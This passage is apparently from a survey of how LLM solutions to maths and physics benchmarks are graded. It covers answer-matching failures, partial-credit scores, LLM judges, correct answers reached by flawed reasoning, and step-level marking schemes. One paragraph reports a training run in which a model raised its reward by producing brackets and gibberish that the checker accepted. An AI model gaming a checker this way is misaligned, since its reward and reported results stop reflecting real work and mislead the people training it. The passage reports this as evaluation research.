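According to *PHYBench* (Qiu, Guo and colleagues, 2025), this program extracts the final answer from the response, cleans up the typesetting and converts the formula into a form that SymPy, a computer algebra library, can read. SymPy then simplifies this formula and the reference answer and tests whether they are equal. An error at any stage gives a score of zero. The Yale team does not say which stage failed for the rope problem. The program probably failed to extract or convert the answer rather than to recognize the formulas as equal, since moving a square root out of a denominator is routine for SymPy.

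A score of zero doesn't show whether the program compared the answer and rejected it or could not read it. Xin separated the two cases when testing four checkers on rewritten answers. One checker returned a verdict on only 87.3% of the equivalent answers, but every verdict was correct, so it needed to read more answers rather than compare them better, as the other three did.

Recognizing a correct answer sometimes also requires some physics. In one PRISM-Physics problem, a diver of mass m enters the water, where drag slows the diver with a force bV². The model wrote the equation of motion as m dV/dt = −bV², while the reference solution had m d²x/dt² = −b(dx/dt)². These are the same equation because the speed V is dx/dt, but a program comparing symbols can't match them without that definition. The rest of the answer also agreed, apart from trivial differences such as "≈ 5.76 m" instead of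 "= 5.76 m". The reviewer wrote that the two responses were identical, but the program had given zero for the whole problem.

Automatic markers also mishandle simpler answers. According to Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify*, the marker for its earlier ranking of models could not handle answers including "100%", intervals and matrices, and treated 1/3 and 0.333333 as different. *Rethinking Math Reasoning Evaluation* (Yosef, Anschel and colleagues, 2026) shows similar failures in two popular marking frameworks, Lighteval and SimpleRL, and proposes an LLM judge instead. *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* (2026) reports that switching checkers can change the measured accuracy of some Qwen3 models on a standard mathematics test by about 80 percentage points. These were base models, which are not trained to follow instructions, so their answers are harder to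 extract than usual.

### Partial credit for a near miss

PHYBench also has a second score, the expression edit distance (EED), which gives partial credit for a final formula that is nearly right. The program draws each formula as a tree in which every number, variable, function and operation is a node. It then finds the cheapest way to turn the reference tree into the submitted one by inserting, deleting or replacing nodes. If this takes D changes and the reference tree has N nodes, then r = D/N, and the score out of 100 is

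- 100 if r = 0
- 60 − 100r if r is between 0 and 0.6
- 0 if r is 0.6 or more.

Each change normally counts as 1. When a whole branch of more than five nodes is inserted or deleted, each node after the fifth counts as only 0.6, so that an answer that leaves out one physical effect does not lose all its credit.

The answer to the ramp problem, 2√(HL(sin θ − μ cos θ)), has 13 nodes when drawn by hand as a tree: three multiplications, a subtraction, a square root, a sine, a cosine, the number 2, H, L, μ and two θs. "Missing friction" leads to 2√(HL sin θ). To turn the reference answer into this, the program has to delete five nodes (the subtraction, one multiplication, μ, the cosine and its θ), so r is 5/13, or about 0.38, and the score is about 22.

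"Other route" and "cancelling errors" both get 100 because the EED depends only on the final answer. "Bare formula" gets zero for its guess of 2 m. "Other route, unfinished" also gets zero, because it ends with an equation that still has to be solved for d, and PHYBench accepts only a finished expression. It therefore scores below "missing friction", although every line is correct.

The distance between two formulas is a poor measure of how serious a mistake is. A student who writes sin θ + μ cos θ has made friction push the block down the ramp, but the formula differs from the correct answer by a single node and scores 52. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats all nodes alike and does not check whether an expression makes physical sense, for example whether its units are right.

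Qiu and colleagues' main argument for partial credit is statistical. Right-or-wrong marking gives every wrong answer the same score, so it takes many problems to tell two weak models apart. They repeatedly resampled the problems to measure how much each model's score varied relative to the size of the score. They estimate that 500 problems marked with the EED distinguish models about as well as 1,500 marked right or wrong. The two methods rank the models almost identically.

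This advantage applies only to random variation. If the program consistently fails to read a correct answer, more problems or a finer scale won't help. The rope answer received an EED of zero, without even the partial credit given for a near miss. Partial credit can also hide a false rejection, since an equivalent answer that gets 50 looks like a small mistake. Ansari and colleagues therefore counted a PHYBench answer as accepted only if its EED was 100.

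### Rule-based programs and language models as checkers

The obvious remedy is a checker that handles mathematics more flexibly. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared rule-based programs and language models as checkers on 8,000 answers to mathematics problems. GPT-4o was used to label each answer correct or incorrect, and its labels agreed closely with those of two people on a sample of 1,000.

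Gupta and Joshi took their averages for rule-based programs from this study, but on the hardest of its four problem sets, the simplest program accepted only 78% of correct answers. The programs also rejected more correct answers from stronger models, which solved more complex problems. In one example, the program rejected n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)/24 when the reference answer used the symbol for the number of ways to choose 4 things from n. In another, the program failed to match 45° with π/4.

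Huang and colleagues then tried a hybrid, in which a language model rechecks only the answers that the program rejects. With the best small checking model, the hybrid accepted 97.6% of correct answers on the hardest set, up from 87.7% for the program alone. The proportion of accepted answers that were correct fell only from 98.8% to 98.0%.

Language models can also accept answers that are plainly wrong. Huang and colleagues replaced the answers to 471 problems with 13 kinds of nonsense or trick answers, such as a single bracket, meaningless text, or an explanation with no valid answer. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics, accepted 61.6% of the explanations. The much larger Qwen2.5-72B accepted at most 1.3% of the answers in any of the six main categories. Size alone did not prevent the errors, because the equally large mathematical version accepted 37.8% of the explanations.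 Two small checkers trained to give a verdict without writing out their reasoning rejected the false answers about as reliably as Qwen2.5-72B.

These weaknesses matter most in training, where a model can discover them by trial and error. In one experiment, the model's reward suddenly rose after about 450 rounds while its answers got worse, because the checker was accepting single brackets and long stretches of gibberish. Another hybrid checker, whose language model had no special training for checking, avoided this problem. Training with it gave an average of 57.3% on six mathematics tests, against 55.0% with the program alone.

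A language model can also reject more correct answers than a rule-based checker. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, in which a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. An LLM checker rejected 16.2% of the correct answers and accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones. But programs can accept wrong answers too. One of the four that Xin tested allowed a difference of one part in 10,000, so it accepted 10,001 when the answer was 10,000. This tolerance suits a measured length but not a counting problem.

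### What counts against the rule itself

Researchers still use final-answer matching despite these problems because a program can mark thousands of answers without anyone reading them and give the same marks each time. *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, attributes the method's continued use to its simplicity and reproducibility, but criticises it for ignoring the reasoning.

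The rule also ignores the route a solution takes. Qiu and colleagues defend it by arguing that a physics problem often has several valid solutions, so it is hard to choose one as the standard. They add that marking the whole process carefully takes so much work that it has typically covered fewer than ten complex problems. "Other route" supports their first point because it loses marks under step matching.

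The 95 grader errors do not weaken this defence much. The Yale team's corrected scores also come from final-answer matching, with a better checker, so the errors reflect flaws in the programs, not in the rule. But replacing a program with an LLM judge loses some of the rule's advantages, because the judge costs more, its verdicts may vary, and it can be fooled. Huang and colleagues' hybrid is a sensible compromise, since the program still handles the easy cases.

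The audit also weakens one argument for scoring steps instead of final answers. Zhao and colleagues had pointed to the gap between GPT-5's final-answer and step scores on hard PRISM-Physics problems. If their program rejected correct final answers as often as it did in the audit, part of that gap comes from false rejections rather than incomplete solutions.

Most of the 143 benchmark errors would affect any scoring rule that relies on the same materials. For example, one PRISM-Physics question asks how long an electron takes to reach a detector and offers three times to choose from, but gives neither a distance nor a speed. GPT-5.6-Sol replied that the information was insufficient, and the marker rejected this because the reference answer was 33 nanoseconds.

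Some reference errors do more harm under final-answer matching, because the whole score depends on one line. An HLE-Physics question asks for the ratio of two quantities, neither of which can be negative. The reference solution has the right algebra but a slip in the final arithmetic, giving −√2 instead of 2 − √2. A student who solves the problem correctly gets zero under final-answer matching, but under step matching could still earn credit for the earlier formulas and would lose credit only for the last one.

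The clearest evidence against the rule comes from answers that really were wrong. The team looked at 45 questions from the corrected benchmarks on which GPT-5.6-Sol had fewer than two answers accepted in four attempts. In one, the model had to find and add three numbers called symmetry factors. In all four attempts it correctly found 48, 16 and 128, but then added their reciprocals. In a question about light passing through two slits, it used the wavelength it was supposed to exclude, but its expression was otherwise equivalent to the reference answer. A better checker would still give these attempts zero, while an examiner with a marking scheme would probably give them most of the marks.

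Such cases show how the rule can undervalue good work, but the audit provides little evidence about whether it also overvalues flawed work. On the four benchmarks where reviewers saw only rejected answers, nobody checked the reasoning behind the 252 answers the markers had accepted.

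## Correct answers reached by wrong arguments

The Yale physicists read answers that markers had rejected. Markers can also make the opposite mistake, false acceptance, by passing a solution with flawed reasoning, usually because its final answer is right. "Cancelling errors" is an example, since it has two wrong equations but the right answer.

Changing the numbers in the question would not reveal this student's errors, because the two cancel for any ramp. Usually somebody has to read the working. Researchers who have done so report false acceptance rates (the share of right-answer solutions with flawed reasoning) from about 1% to 100%. Differences in the models, the difficulty of the problems and what counts as a flaw each explain some of this range.

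### Early measurements on competition problems

In *Brains vs. Bytes*, Mahdavi, Daliri and colleagues (2025) had seven evaluators read models' solutions to 455 problems shortlisted for the International Mathematical Olympiad between 2009 and 2023. The evaluators were former national-level medallists or people who held or were studying for a relevant PhD. They called a solution correct only if it dealt with every part of the problem and had no significant errors. Some problems ask for a definite answer, such as a number or a function, so the team could compare the evaluators' judgements with final-answer matching.

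| Model | Fully correct, all problems | Right final answer, where there is one | Fully correct, among right final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 3.8% | 63.2% | 0% |
| o3-mini | 3.3% | 48.3% | 14.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 0.0% | 43.8% | 0% |
| o1-mini | 0.0% | 35.0% | 0% |
| o1 | 1.9% | 30.8% | 12.5% |

The last column implies false acceptance rates of 86% to 100%. The non-zero figures, one in seven and one in eight, may come from only a few solutions. The standard for a correct solution was also high. In one of Mahdavi and colleagues' examples, a model has to find every function with f(x² − y²) = xf(x) − yf(y). It tries f(x) = kx, confirms that it works and stops. The answer and the check are both correct, but the model has not ruled out other functions, which is most of the problem. The team found that this kind of guessing and testing was more common on problems with a final answer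 than on pure proofs.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, used a more lenient standard. Their annotators ignored minor mistakes that did not affect the answer, but counted missing essential steps, faulty logic, miscalculations and misunderstood concepts as errors. Llama-3.1-70B listed seven steps for one problem, such as deriving a formula and simplifying it, and gave the right answer, 245, without carrying out any of them. A Qwen model calculated ∛4 + ∛2 + 1 as 3.32 instead of 3.85, but its answer was still right because the question needed only the whole-number part, 3.

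The team took 100 problems from MATH (high-school competitions), 90 from AIME (a harder American contest) and 100 from OmniMATH (olympiad level). For the largest Qwen model, the false acceptance rate rose with difficulty. On AIME, the general-purpose Llama models had higher rates than the Qwen models, which specialise in mathematics. Even the smallest Qwen model, with 1.5 billion parameters, had a lower rate than the 70-billion-parameter Llama.

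#### Drawing many solutions and picking one

A common way to improve a model's results is to generate many solutions and choose among them. In "best-of-N", a second model scores N solutions and keeps the highest-scoring one. A variant adds up the scores of all solutions that share an answer and picks the answer with the highest total. Wang and colleagues tried both, along with two methods that search step by step. Accuracy generally rose with N, whether a program checked the answers or people checked the working. But the gap between the two measures remained, so answer checking still accepted some solutions with unsound working.

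The problem was worse with pass@N, which counts a problem as solved if any of N attempts has the right answer. Suppose a model cannot solve a problem but reaches the right answer by a bad argument once in every 20 attempts. The chance of at least one right answer in 64 attempts is 1 − 0.95⁶⁴, or about 96%, although none of the solutions is sound. By Wang and colleagues' human marking, the most that better selection could achieve was considerably lower than pass@N, which researchers often treat as the upper limit.

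### Miracle steps

*Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) classifies the ways a wrong argument can reach a correct answer. The researchers studied Qwen3-4B, a small model they had trained by rewarding correct final answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a list of flaws from 680 solutions to 170 competition problems, and four annotators then read the solutions and revised the list.

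A miracle step is a jump to a correct expression or answer that the preceding steps don't support. In one example, a model solves a wrong equation, gets x = −827, and on the next line writes x = 73, which is correct. In another, the model has to find all pairs of functions f and g that satisfy a complicated equation. After two pairs fail, it proposes f(n) = n and g(n) = 1, the right answer, with no derivation. It checks this pair only for n = 1, then rules out all others with an argument that miscalculates f(f(n)) as n² instead of n.

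The annotators found six types of flaw, and one solution could contain several.

| Type | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | Dividing by x without checking that x is not 0, when the solution is x = 2 | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancelling the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| Overgeneralization | Testing n = 1, 2 and 3, then asserting a true rule for every n | 21 |
| Miracle step | Confused working followed by the right value | 21 |
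| Unverified assumption | Assuming that the largest triangle is equilateral, which happens to be true | 18 |
| Outcome irrelevance | Finding x = −5 instead of 5, when the question asks for the size of x | 15 |

"Cancelling errors" belongs to the last type, which also includes pairs of mistakes that cancel. The most common type is arguably the least serious. An examiner might deduct one mark or none for the missing check on x, but would find little left to credit after a miracle step.

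To find out where the miraculous answers came from, the team made the model answer without any working and collected its 64 most likely answers. The correct answer was among them for 33% to 73% of the problems, depending on the benchmark. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 random guesses would include the right one only 6.4% of the time. The model's 64 answers included the correct one for 83% of problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% for those with other types of flaw. Mang and colleagues suspect that the model remembered some answers from its training data, but acknowledge that the evidence is only correlational.

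#### The 32-question challenge set

The team then tested four leading models of September 2025 on 32 questions that the small model had answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but never by a sound argument. Each leading model answered each question once, and people marked the solutions.

| Model | Right answers | Flawed | False acceptance rate | Sound solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking | 29 | 4 | 13.8% | 25 |
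| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 | 8 | 29.6% | 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (thinking) | 26 | 11 | 42.3% | 15 |
| o4-mini | 25 | 12 | 48.0% | 13 |

These rates are weak evidence of how often the models do this on ordinary problems. The team chose questions that another model had failed in exactly this way, so their answers are easier to reach than to justify. The rate for o4-mini may also be too high, because its solutions were so brief that annotators sometimes could not tell whether it had missed a step or just not written it down. Many of the flaws were gaps in the argument; in one geometry problem, for example, none of the models considered the different orders in which four points could lie on a line.

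A larger sample gives a better idea of how often correct answers usually come from flawed reasoning, at least for a small model. To check an automatic judge, people graded 859 solutions with correct answers from two versions of Qwen3-4B and found flawed reasoning in 304 (35%). The rate was 14% on MATH, 41% on AIME, 45% on the AMC (an easier American contest) and 53% on OlympiadBench (olympiad-level problems).

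### Rewarding the working

Rewarding only final answers reinforces a miracle step, an unjustified jump to the correct answer, as strongly as a proof. Mang and colleagues therefore replaced the right-or-wrong reward with a score based on a marking scheme. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a ten-point scheme for each problem, with instructions to allow any valid method, and scored sample solutions against it. They trained a small model to reproduce these scores and used the score it gave each solution as the reward. They then trained two copies of Qwen3-4B on the same roughly 9,000 problems, one with each kind of reward.

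On AIME 2024, with 1,024 attempts per problem, the final-answer version got at least one right answer on 57.9% of the problems, and the marking-scheme version on 83.9%. When Gemini also had to approve the reasoning, the figures were 26.7% and 62.6%. Across the test problems, miracle steps fell 71%, from 175 to 50. Errors with no effect on the answer rose from 67 to 118, which the team attributes to longer and more detailed solutions.

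The change appears smaller under human marking. People found flaws in 152 of 403 solutions with right answers from the version trained on final answers, and in 153 of 457 from the version trained on marking schemes. The false acceptance rate fell only from 38% to 33%, although the number of sound solutions rose from 251 to 304. Gemini counted the miracle steps, and the count left out any solution to which it had given full marks. Gemini also wrote the marking schemes and supplied the scores for training, so the experiment cannot separate the benefit of a marking scheme from that of a strong teacher.

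### Rates in stronger models

Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, report that the gap between the accuracy of models' answers and the accuracy of their reasoning is smaller in the best and largest models. In 2024, Nguyen and colleagues had found the opposite, a gap of about 16 percentage points that grew with model size. Arkoudas and Batzoglou tested 24 models on ProofGrid, a set of tasks in a logical notation so simple that a program can check every line of a proof. They measured the gap by asking models whether a given proof was correct and then having them justify the verdict in detail. They think the best models rely less on superficial patterns and more on working through the logic.

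This is good evidence of a trend, but a verdict on a proof in abstract logic is quite different from the answer to a physics problem. Even the best models wrote proofs containing steps that they rejected when given them in isolation.

Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, provide a newer measurement, and in physics. They collected 237 solutions to 79 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, written by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of these, 154 had the right final answer, and 24 of the 154 (15.6%) contained an error. The errors differed in importance:

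- 8 were in an exploratory passage or were repaired before the end.
- 7 were in side remarks.
- 7 were slips in numbers or algebra that did not change the answer.
- 2 undermined the argument for the answer.

In one of the last two cases, the question asked how fitting a mute to a violin changes certain quantities, including whether the frequency goes up or down. The model correctly answered "down", but its reason was that the amplitude of a vibration falls. The frequency falls because the mute adds mass.

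The false acceptance rate is therefore 15.6% if any false statement counts and 1.3% if only the last two do. Neither figure is directly comparable with the earlier ones. Yeadon and colleagues counted a false remark even if the model later corrected it, but did not count a missing derivation or an unsupported plausible claim, so a miracle step could pass. The labels came from physicists and from a debate between two language models, and the lead author settled disagreements, including those over 16 of the 24 cases. The reference answers were also available during labelling, which could have made subtle errors easier to miss in solutions with correct answers.

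### Counting false acceptances automatically

Reading solutions is slow, so researchers want LLM judges to do it. In early 2025, these judges could not reliably grade olympiad proofs. Mahdavi and colleagues found that o1 accepted 31% of correct solutions and 39% of incorrect ones.

Newer judges are better but still miss flawed reasoning more often when the final answer is right. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) damaged the reasoning in solutions to mathematics problems but kept the correct answers. They shuffled the steps, removed an essential step, left a necessary fact out of the question or substituted a circular argument. Claude Fable 5 gave less than full marks to 83.4% of these solutions, GPT-5 to 51.6% and o1 to 25.2%. People did so for 74.5% of an easier subset. When the answer was wrong too, the models caught at least 97.4% of the flawed solutions.

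Some of the planted flaws are debatable. For example, one solution uses invented principles to justify an answer of 20 trucks for a collection of 60 vehicles with twice as many cars as trucks. GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks. The solution never derives the number, but it includes a valid check that 20 trucks and twice as many cars make 60.

Judges can also find too many flaws. Mang and colleagues had people mark 859 solutions. Gemini 2.5 Pro missed only 9 of the 304 flawed ones, but it flagged 93 of the 555 that people had accepted. Using its verdicts instead of the human ones would raise the measured false acceptance rate from 35% to 45%. Under its instructions, which described six kinds of flaw, it had to flag anything imprecise. This probably made it stricter than the judges in Sun and colleagues' test. An automatic count of flawed solutions can be too high or too low, depending on the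 judge and its instructions.

### When false acceptance changes a ranking

If a model gets a share a of the final answers right and its false acceptance rate is f, its share of sound solutions is

s = a(1 − f).

When f is the same for every model, counting only sound solutions lowers all the scores by the same proportion and keeps the ranking the same. Two models with 90% and 80% of answers right and an f of 20% would have 72% and 64% sound solutions. If the second model's f were only 5%, it would have 76% and rank first.

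On the 32-question challenge set, the share of correct answers reached by wrong arguments varied widely between models. It was lower for models with more correct answers, so excluding answers with wrong arguments left the order unchanged and widened the gap between first and last from 4 questions to 12. The order did change on the olympiad shortlist. DeepSeek R1 came first on final answers, but none of its correct answers there had a fully correct solution, while o1 moved from last to second. However, DeepSeek R1 also had the highest share of fully correct solutions across all the problems, so its zero on this subset is weak evidence that it reasoned worse than the others.

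Scoring reasoning may also rank models more consistently than scoring final answers. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) compares rankings of the same models under four prompting methods. The average correlation between the rankings was 0.72 for a score based on reasoning quality and 0.49 for answer accuracy. A consistent ranking can still be wrong, since a scorer that always favours one writing style would also produce consistent rankings.

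Small differences in the false acceptance rate f matter most when final-answer scores are close together, as they now are on the best-known contests. According to *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), GPT-5.5 scores 97% on both AIME and HMMT, another competition for high-school students, and these contests no longer separate the leading models. If one model gets 97% of answers right and another 95%, their order reverses if the first model's f is just over two percentage points higher. In Yeadon and colleagues' physics solutions, errors that undermined the argument were too rare, at 1.3% overall, to make such a reversal likely. If every false statement counts, the overall rate is 15.6%, which easily allows a difference of that size, so the choice of marking standard could decide which model comes first.

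## Physics solutions marked step by step against a reference

An automatic marker that checks the working can catch errors even when the final answer is correct. But it needs rules for what counts as a step and what to compare each step with, and both rules affect the mark for a solution such as "other route", which is sound but does not follow the reference.

### Pairing the steps

PhysReason, a 2025 set of 1,200 physics problems with step-by-step solutions, has a step-level scorer called PSAS-S. *HIPHO* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes PSAS-S as finding the first wrong step in a model's output. According to *PhysMent* (Chan, Jha and colleagues, 2026), PhysReason's step-level evaluation covers the use of theorems, understanding of the physical process, calculation and analysis of conditions.

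Which wrong step comes first depends on the order in which the solver writes. In "cancelling errors", the student gets the acceleration right and then goes wrong on the speed, so the first error is in the second line. A student who made the same two mistakes but began with the fall would go wrong in the first line. The physics is the same in either order, because the time of the fall does not depend on the ramp. A marker that credits the steps before the first error would credit one step in the first case and none in the second.

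*Unveiling Fine-Grained Visual Traces*, the April 2026 paper that introduced StepSTEM, also uses the order of the reference solution. Its marker runs the reference and the submission through a small language model, Qwen3.5-9B, and uses the model's attention weights to measure how strongly the words of each reference step are linked to those of each submitted step. It then searches for the best set of pairs that do not cross. If the third reference step is paired with the fifth submitted step, for example, the fourth reference step cannot be paired with the second submitted step. The submission may skip steps.

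Many physics solutions have branches that can come in either order, which weakens the paper's argument that the ban on crossing respects cause and effect. Suppose a student correctly solves the ramp problem with all six reference formulas but starts with F4, H = ½gt². Pairing F4 would rule out pairing F1, F2 and F3, so the marker can match at most five of the six formulas.

This comparison, L, supplies half of the process score. For the other half, G, an LLM judge reads the whole solution and decides whether it covers each key point of the reference. The combined score is

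S = √((L² + G²)/2),

which is higher than the ordinary average whenever L and G differ. With L = 0.3 and G = 0.9, for example, S is 0.67 instead of 0.6. The judge's instructions are generous too. They tell it to give credit when in doubt, and to treat a correct final derivation as evidence for the standard steps leading to it, which is close to prefix credit.

The experts who checked these scores used a much harsher rule. They counted the reference steps a solution covered in order, starting from the first, stopped at the first missing step, and divided by the total number of steps. Measured against F1 to F6, "other route" would score 0/6 because it never states F1. The paper reports that the automatic scores generally rose and fell with the experts' scores on 20 problems. This supports using the automatic scores to tell better solutions from worse ones, but is weaker evidence that the scores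 are neither too high nor too low.

### The higher of two scores

HiPhO, the benchmark introduced by Yu and colleagues, contains 360 problems from 13 physics olympiad exams held in 2024 and 2025. Seven of the exams have official marking schemes, which the team converted into lists of criteria that a model can apply. Gemini 2.5 Flash then awarded points for the steps. A separate check covers the final answer, using a program first and a language model if the program finds no match. The score for each problem is

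score = max(answer score, step score).

If there are several official solutions, as in the Nordic-Baltic olympiad, the judge marks the work against each one and the highest result counts.

The rule has two advantages. "Other route" gets full marks for its answer, although it contains only two of the six reference formulas. If the checker cannot read a correct answer, the solver still gets the step marks, so a false rejection loses the solver fewer marks than under final-answer matching.

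However, taking the higher of two scores can only raise a mark. On a question with a single answer, the answer score is either full marks or zero, so the step score matters only if the answer is wrong. "Cancelling errors" therefore gets 6/6, however the judge scores its two false equations. HiPhO accepts every flawed solution that final-answer matching would accept. Yu and colleagues say that human examiners follow the same convention, but the exam boards and physics markers described earlier often refuse full marks for a right answer with wrong working.

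Taking the maximum also turns random marking errors into extra marks. If two scores for the same work are each correct on average, with independent, normally distributed errors of standard deviation σ, the higher score will be too high by an average of σ/√π, or about 0.56σ. With three scores, the excess is about 0.85σ. The bias is probably smaller when one judge applies several marking schemes to the same solution, since the judge is likely to repeat some of its errors, but it is always upward.

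Small marking errors matter because HiPhO also awards medals. Gold in the theory part of the 2025 International Physics Olympiad required 19.7 points, and Gemini 2.5 Flash in thinking mode scored 20.2. In the 2024 exam, GPT-5 scored 20.2 and missed gold by 0.6. Yu and colleagues report that the judge's step scores were within one point of human experts' scores in the examples they compared, but Gemini won gold by only half a point. The judge also belonged to the same model family as one of the winners. Yu and colleagues' conclusion that the best students were still ahead is safer, because the top student in 2025 scored 29.2 and the best model 22.7, even under a rule that favours the solver.

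### More than one reference solution

Additional reference solutions allow credit for different valid methods. In one StepSTEM problem, two masses rotate about a point and the solver has to find their angular momentum. One reference calculates each mass's contribution with vectors, while the other uses the inertia tensor, which describes how the mass is distributed. GPT-5.4's solution was closer to the first reference and Gemini 3.1 Pro's to the second. Both had the right answer, but with only one reference, one of them would have lost marks for its choice of method.

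*Unveiling Fine-Grained Visual Traces* reports that the same solution can get substantially different scores against different references. It plots the gap between the best and worst match for each model but gives no average in the text. The next table shows the ramp solutions' scores against F1 to F6 and against the energy reference from the first section (F3, H = gd²/(2v²) and F6).

| Solution | Reference F1–F6 | Energy reference | Better of the two references | HiPhO's rule with F1–F6 only |
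|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare formula | 1/6 | 0/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Missing friction | 3/6 | 0/3 | 3/6 | 3/6 |
| Other route | 2/6 | 3/3 | 3/3 | 6/6 |
| Other route, unfinished | 1/6 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| Cancelling errors | 3/6 | 1/3 | 3/6 | 6/6 |

With both references available, the two versions of "other route" rank first and second, and "cancelling errors" stays at 3/6. HiPhO's rule also raises the score of the finished "other route" solution, but not of the unfinished version, which has no final answer to match.

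Other routes to a solution are hard to find. The StepSTEM experts looked for them themselves and gave the problems to Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, keeping any approach that was sound and substantially different. Both models were later tested on the benchmark, so some references may suit their usual methods. A problem with two or three references also gives a solver more chances at a high score than one with a single reference.

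Even a correct solution that follows a recognized route can lose marks. On the angular momentum problem, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved it correctly but scored only 0.65 and 0.70 against their best-matching references. Qwen3.5-122B, which got the answer wrong, scored 0.36. The scores rank the correct solutions above the wrong one here, but 0.65 is a misleading mark for a correct solution.

### Marking the solution's own steps

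Xu and colleagues avoid the problem in PhysElite, where three LLM judges give 1, 0.5 or 0 to each of the solution's own steps and the process score is the average. A step gets 0.5 if it has the right idea but contains a slip, lacks a condition or is incomplete. "Other route" gets full marks under this rule, even if nobody anticipated a solution that uses energy.

The drawback is that another judge may give a different score. Agreement between pairs of judges ranged from 0.81 to 0.87, compared with 0.95 between two human experts on 400 responses. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average of the three judges differed from the human score by 0.06 in mechanics and 0.13 in optics. Errors of this size can easily change the mark on a single solution, but many should cancel out over thousands of problems unless the judges consistently give higher scores to one way of writing.

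In one case, GPT-5.2 and the human expert agreed about the physics but disagreed about how much of it the solver had to write down. The problem involved two identical balls, one twice as hot as the other on the absolute scale, that exchange heat until their temperatures are equal. The response used the standard formula for each ball's entropy change and reached the right total. GPT-5.2 gave that step 0.5 because the response did not describe the reversible process behind the formula. The human expert gave it 1 because the formula can be used with only the initial and final temperatures.

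The scale also allows inconsistent credit for steps that correctly carry forward an earlier error. In an optics problem, Claude Opus 4.6 had to find the thickness of a transparent film from the spacing of the peaks in its spectrum. It misread the spacing as 10 THz instead of about 2.35 THz, then used the correct formula and got 11.5 micrometres instead of about 50. The judge, GPT-5.2, gave the final calculation 0.5. In a problem about a gas, Qwen2.5-VL-72B wrote 27/4 instead of 21/4 in an expression for the heat absorbed, then integrated the wrong expression correctly. GPT-5.2 gave the integration 0. Full credit for these two steps would have raised the first response's score from 0.70 to 0.80 and the second's from 0.50 to 0.70.

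Two reasonable judges could therefore mark the five ramp solutions quite differently. A strict judge might give no credit for a wrong step or any step that depends on it, and half credit for an unfinished last line. A lenient judge might give half credit for slips and for errors carried over from earlier steps, give full credit for a correct final value, and take nothing off for stopping early.

| Solution | Strict judge | Lenient judge |
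|---|---|---|
| Bare formula | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Missing friction | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Other route | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Other route, unfinished | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Cancelling errors | 0.40 | 0.80 |

The strict judge ranks "missing friction" above "cancelling errors", and the lenient judge reverses them. Both give "bare formula" half marks, because one of its two steps, the formula, is correct and the other is a guess. When the score is an average over the student's own steps, a student loses few marks for leaving steps out. A judge could count the missing work as failed steps, but would then need some idea of what a complete solution contains, which the reference had provided.

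*PHYRD*, the benchmark of research problems in theoretical physics, instead fixes the parts of each question and lets solvers choose how to answer them. Its 106 problems have 504 parts, and each part is either right or wrong. In one problem about low-energy gravitons, solvers may choose different conventions for polarization and overall phase.

If the ramp problem asked for derivations of v and then d, "other route" would get 2/2 and its unfinished version 1/2. The other three would get nothing. Zero is fair for "bare formula" and "cancelling errors" but harsh for "missing friction", which loses both parts through one mistake. Marking each part right or wrong leaves fewer borderline marks than a three-point scale for every line, though the marker still has to judge whether a gap in a derivation is serious.

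### How the score changes the comparison

*PHYRD* reports both the average share of parts a model gets right and the share of problems with every part right. The second score is much stricter. On the 63 problems that ask for derivations of published results, five models gave 133 incomplete responses, and 78 of these missed only one part. Qwen3.7-Max beat GLM-5.2 on parts, 84.30% to 82.25%, but lost on whole problems, 52.38% to 53.97%. The gap on whole problems is a single problem, so the reversal is weak evidence about which model is better.

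The choice of score can also affect whether a new method seems to work. When GLM-5.2 had computing and search tools for the other 43 problems, its score on parts rose from 59.34% to 69.43%, but the number it solved completely fell from 14 to 13. Without the tools, it had given no final answer to six of these problems. On the 37 it answered both times, its score on parts barely changed, so the gain came from answering more problems.

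Xu and colleagues also found that the size of an improvement depended on whether final answers or steps were scored. On 400 problems, access to Python raised Claude Opus 4.6's final-answer score by 15.0 points and its step score by 9.3. Diagrams of the intermediate stages raised step scores more than answer scores for all six models tested. A calculation error near the end can make the final answer wrong but affect only one or two steps, while a diagram may help a model set up a problem that it still fails to finish.

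StepSTEM has the most extreme reversals between rankings by process score and by accuracy. GPT-5.4, paired with an image generator, had the highest process score, 71.52, but only the fourth-highest accuracy on questions with text answers. Janus-Pro, an open model that can also generate images, answered 0.37% of those questions correctly, or one in 269, but its process score of 40.99 was higher than the 38.13 of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which answered 38.29% correctly.

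This happens because the reference solutions contain images as well as text. Models that write only text get zero for every image step. Every model that drew pictures scored at least 53 out of 100 on the image comparison, including four that got none of the drawing questions right. On the text comparison, Gemini scored 66.13 and Janus-Pro 24.20. The process score therefore measured the ability to produce pictures as much as to solve the problem.

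These results also show how a graded score can fall below a strict one. Suppose a share a of solutions pass the strict test and receive an average graded score of g₁, while the others receive g₀. The overall graded score is

ag₁ + (1 − a)g₀.

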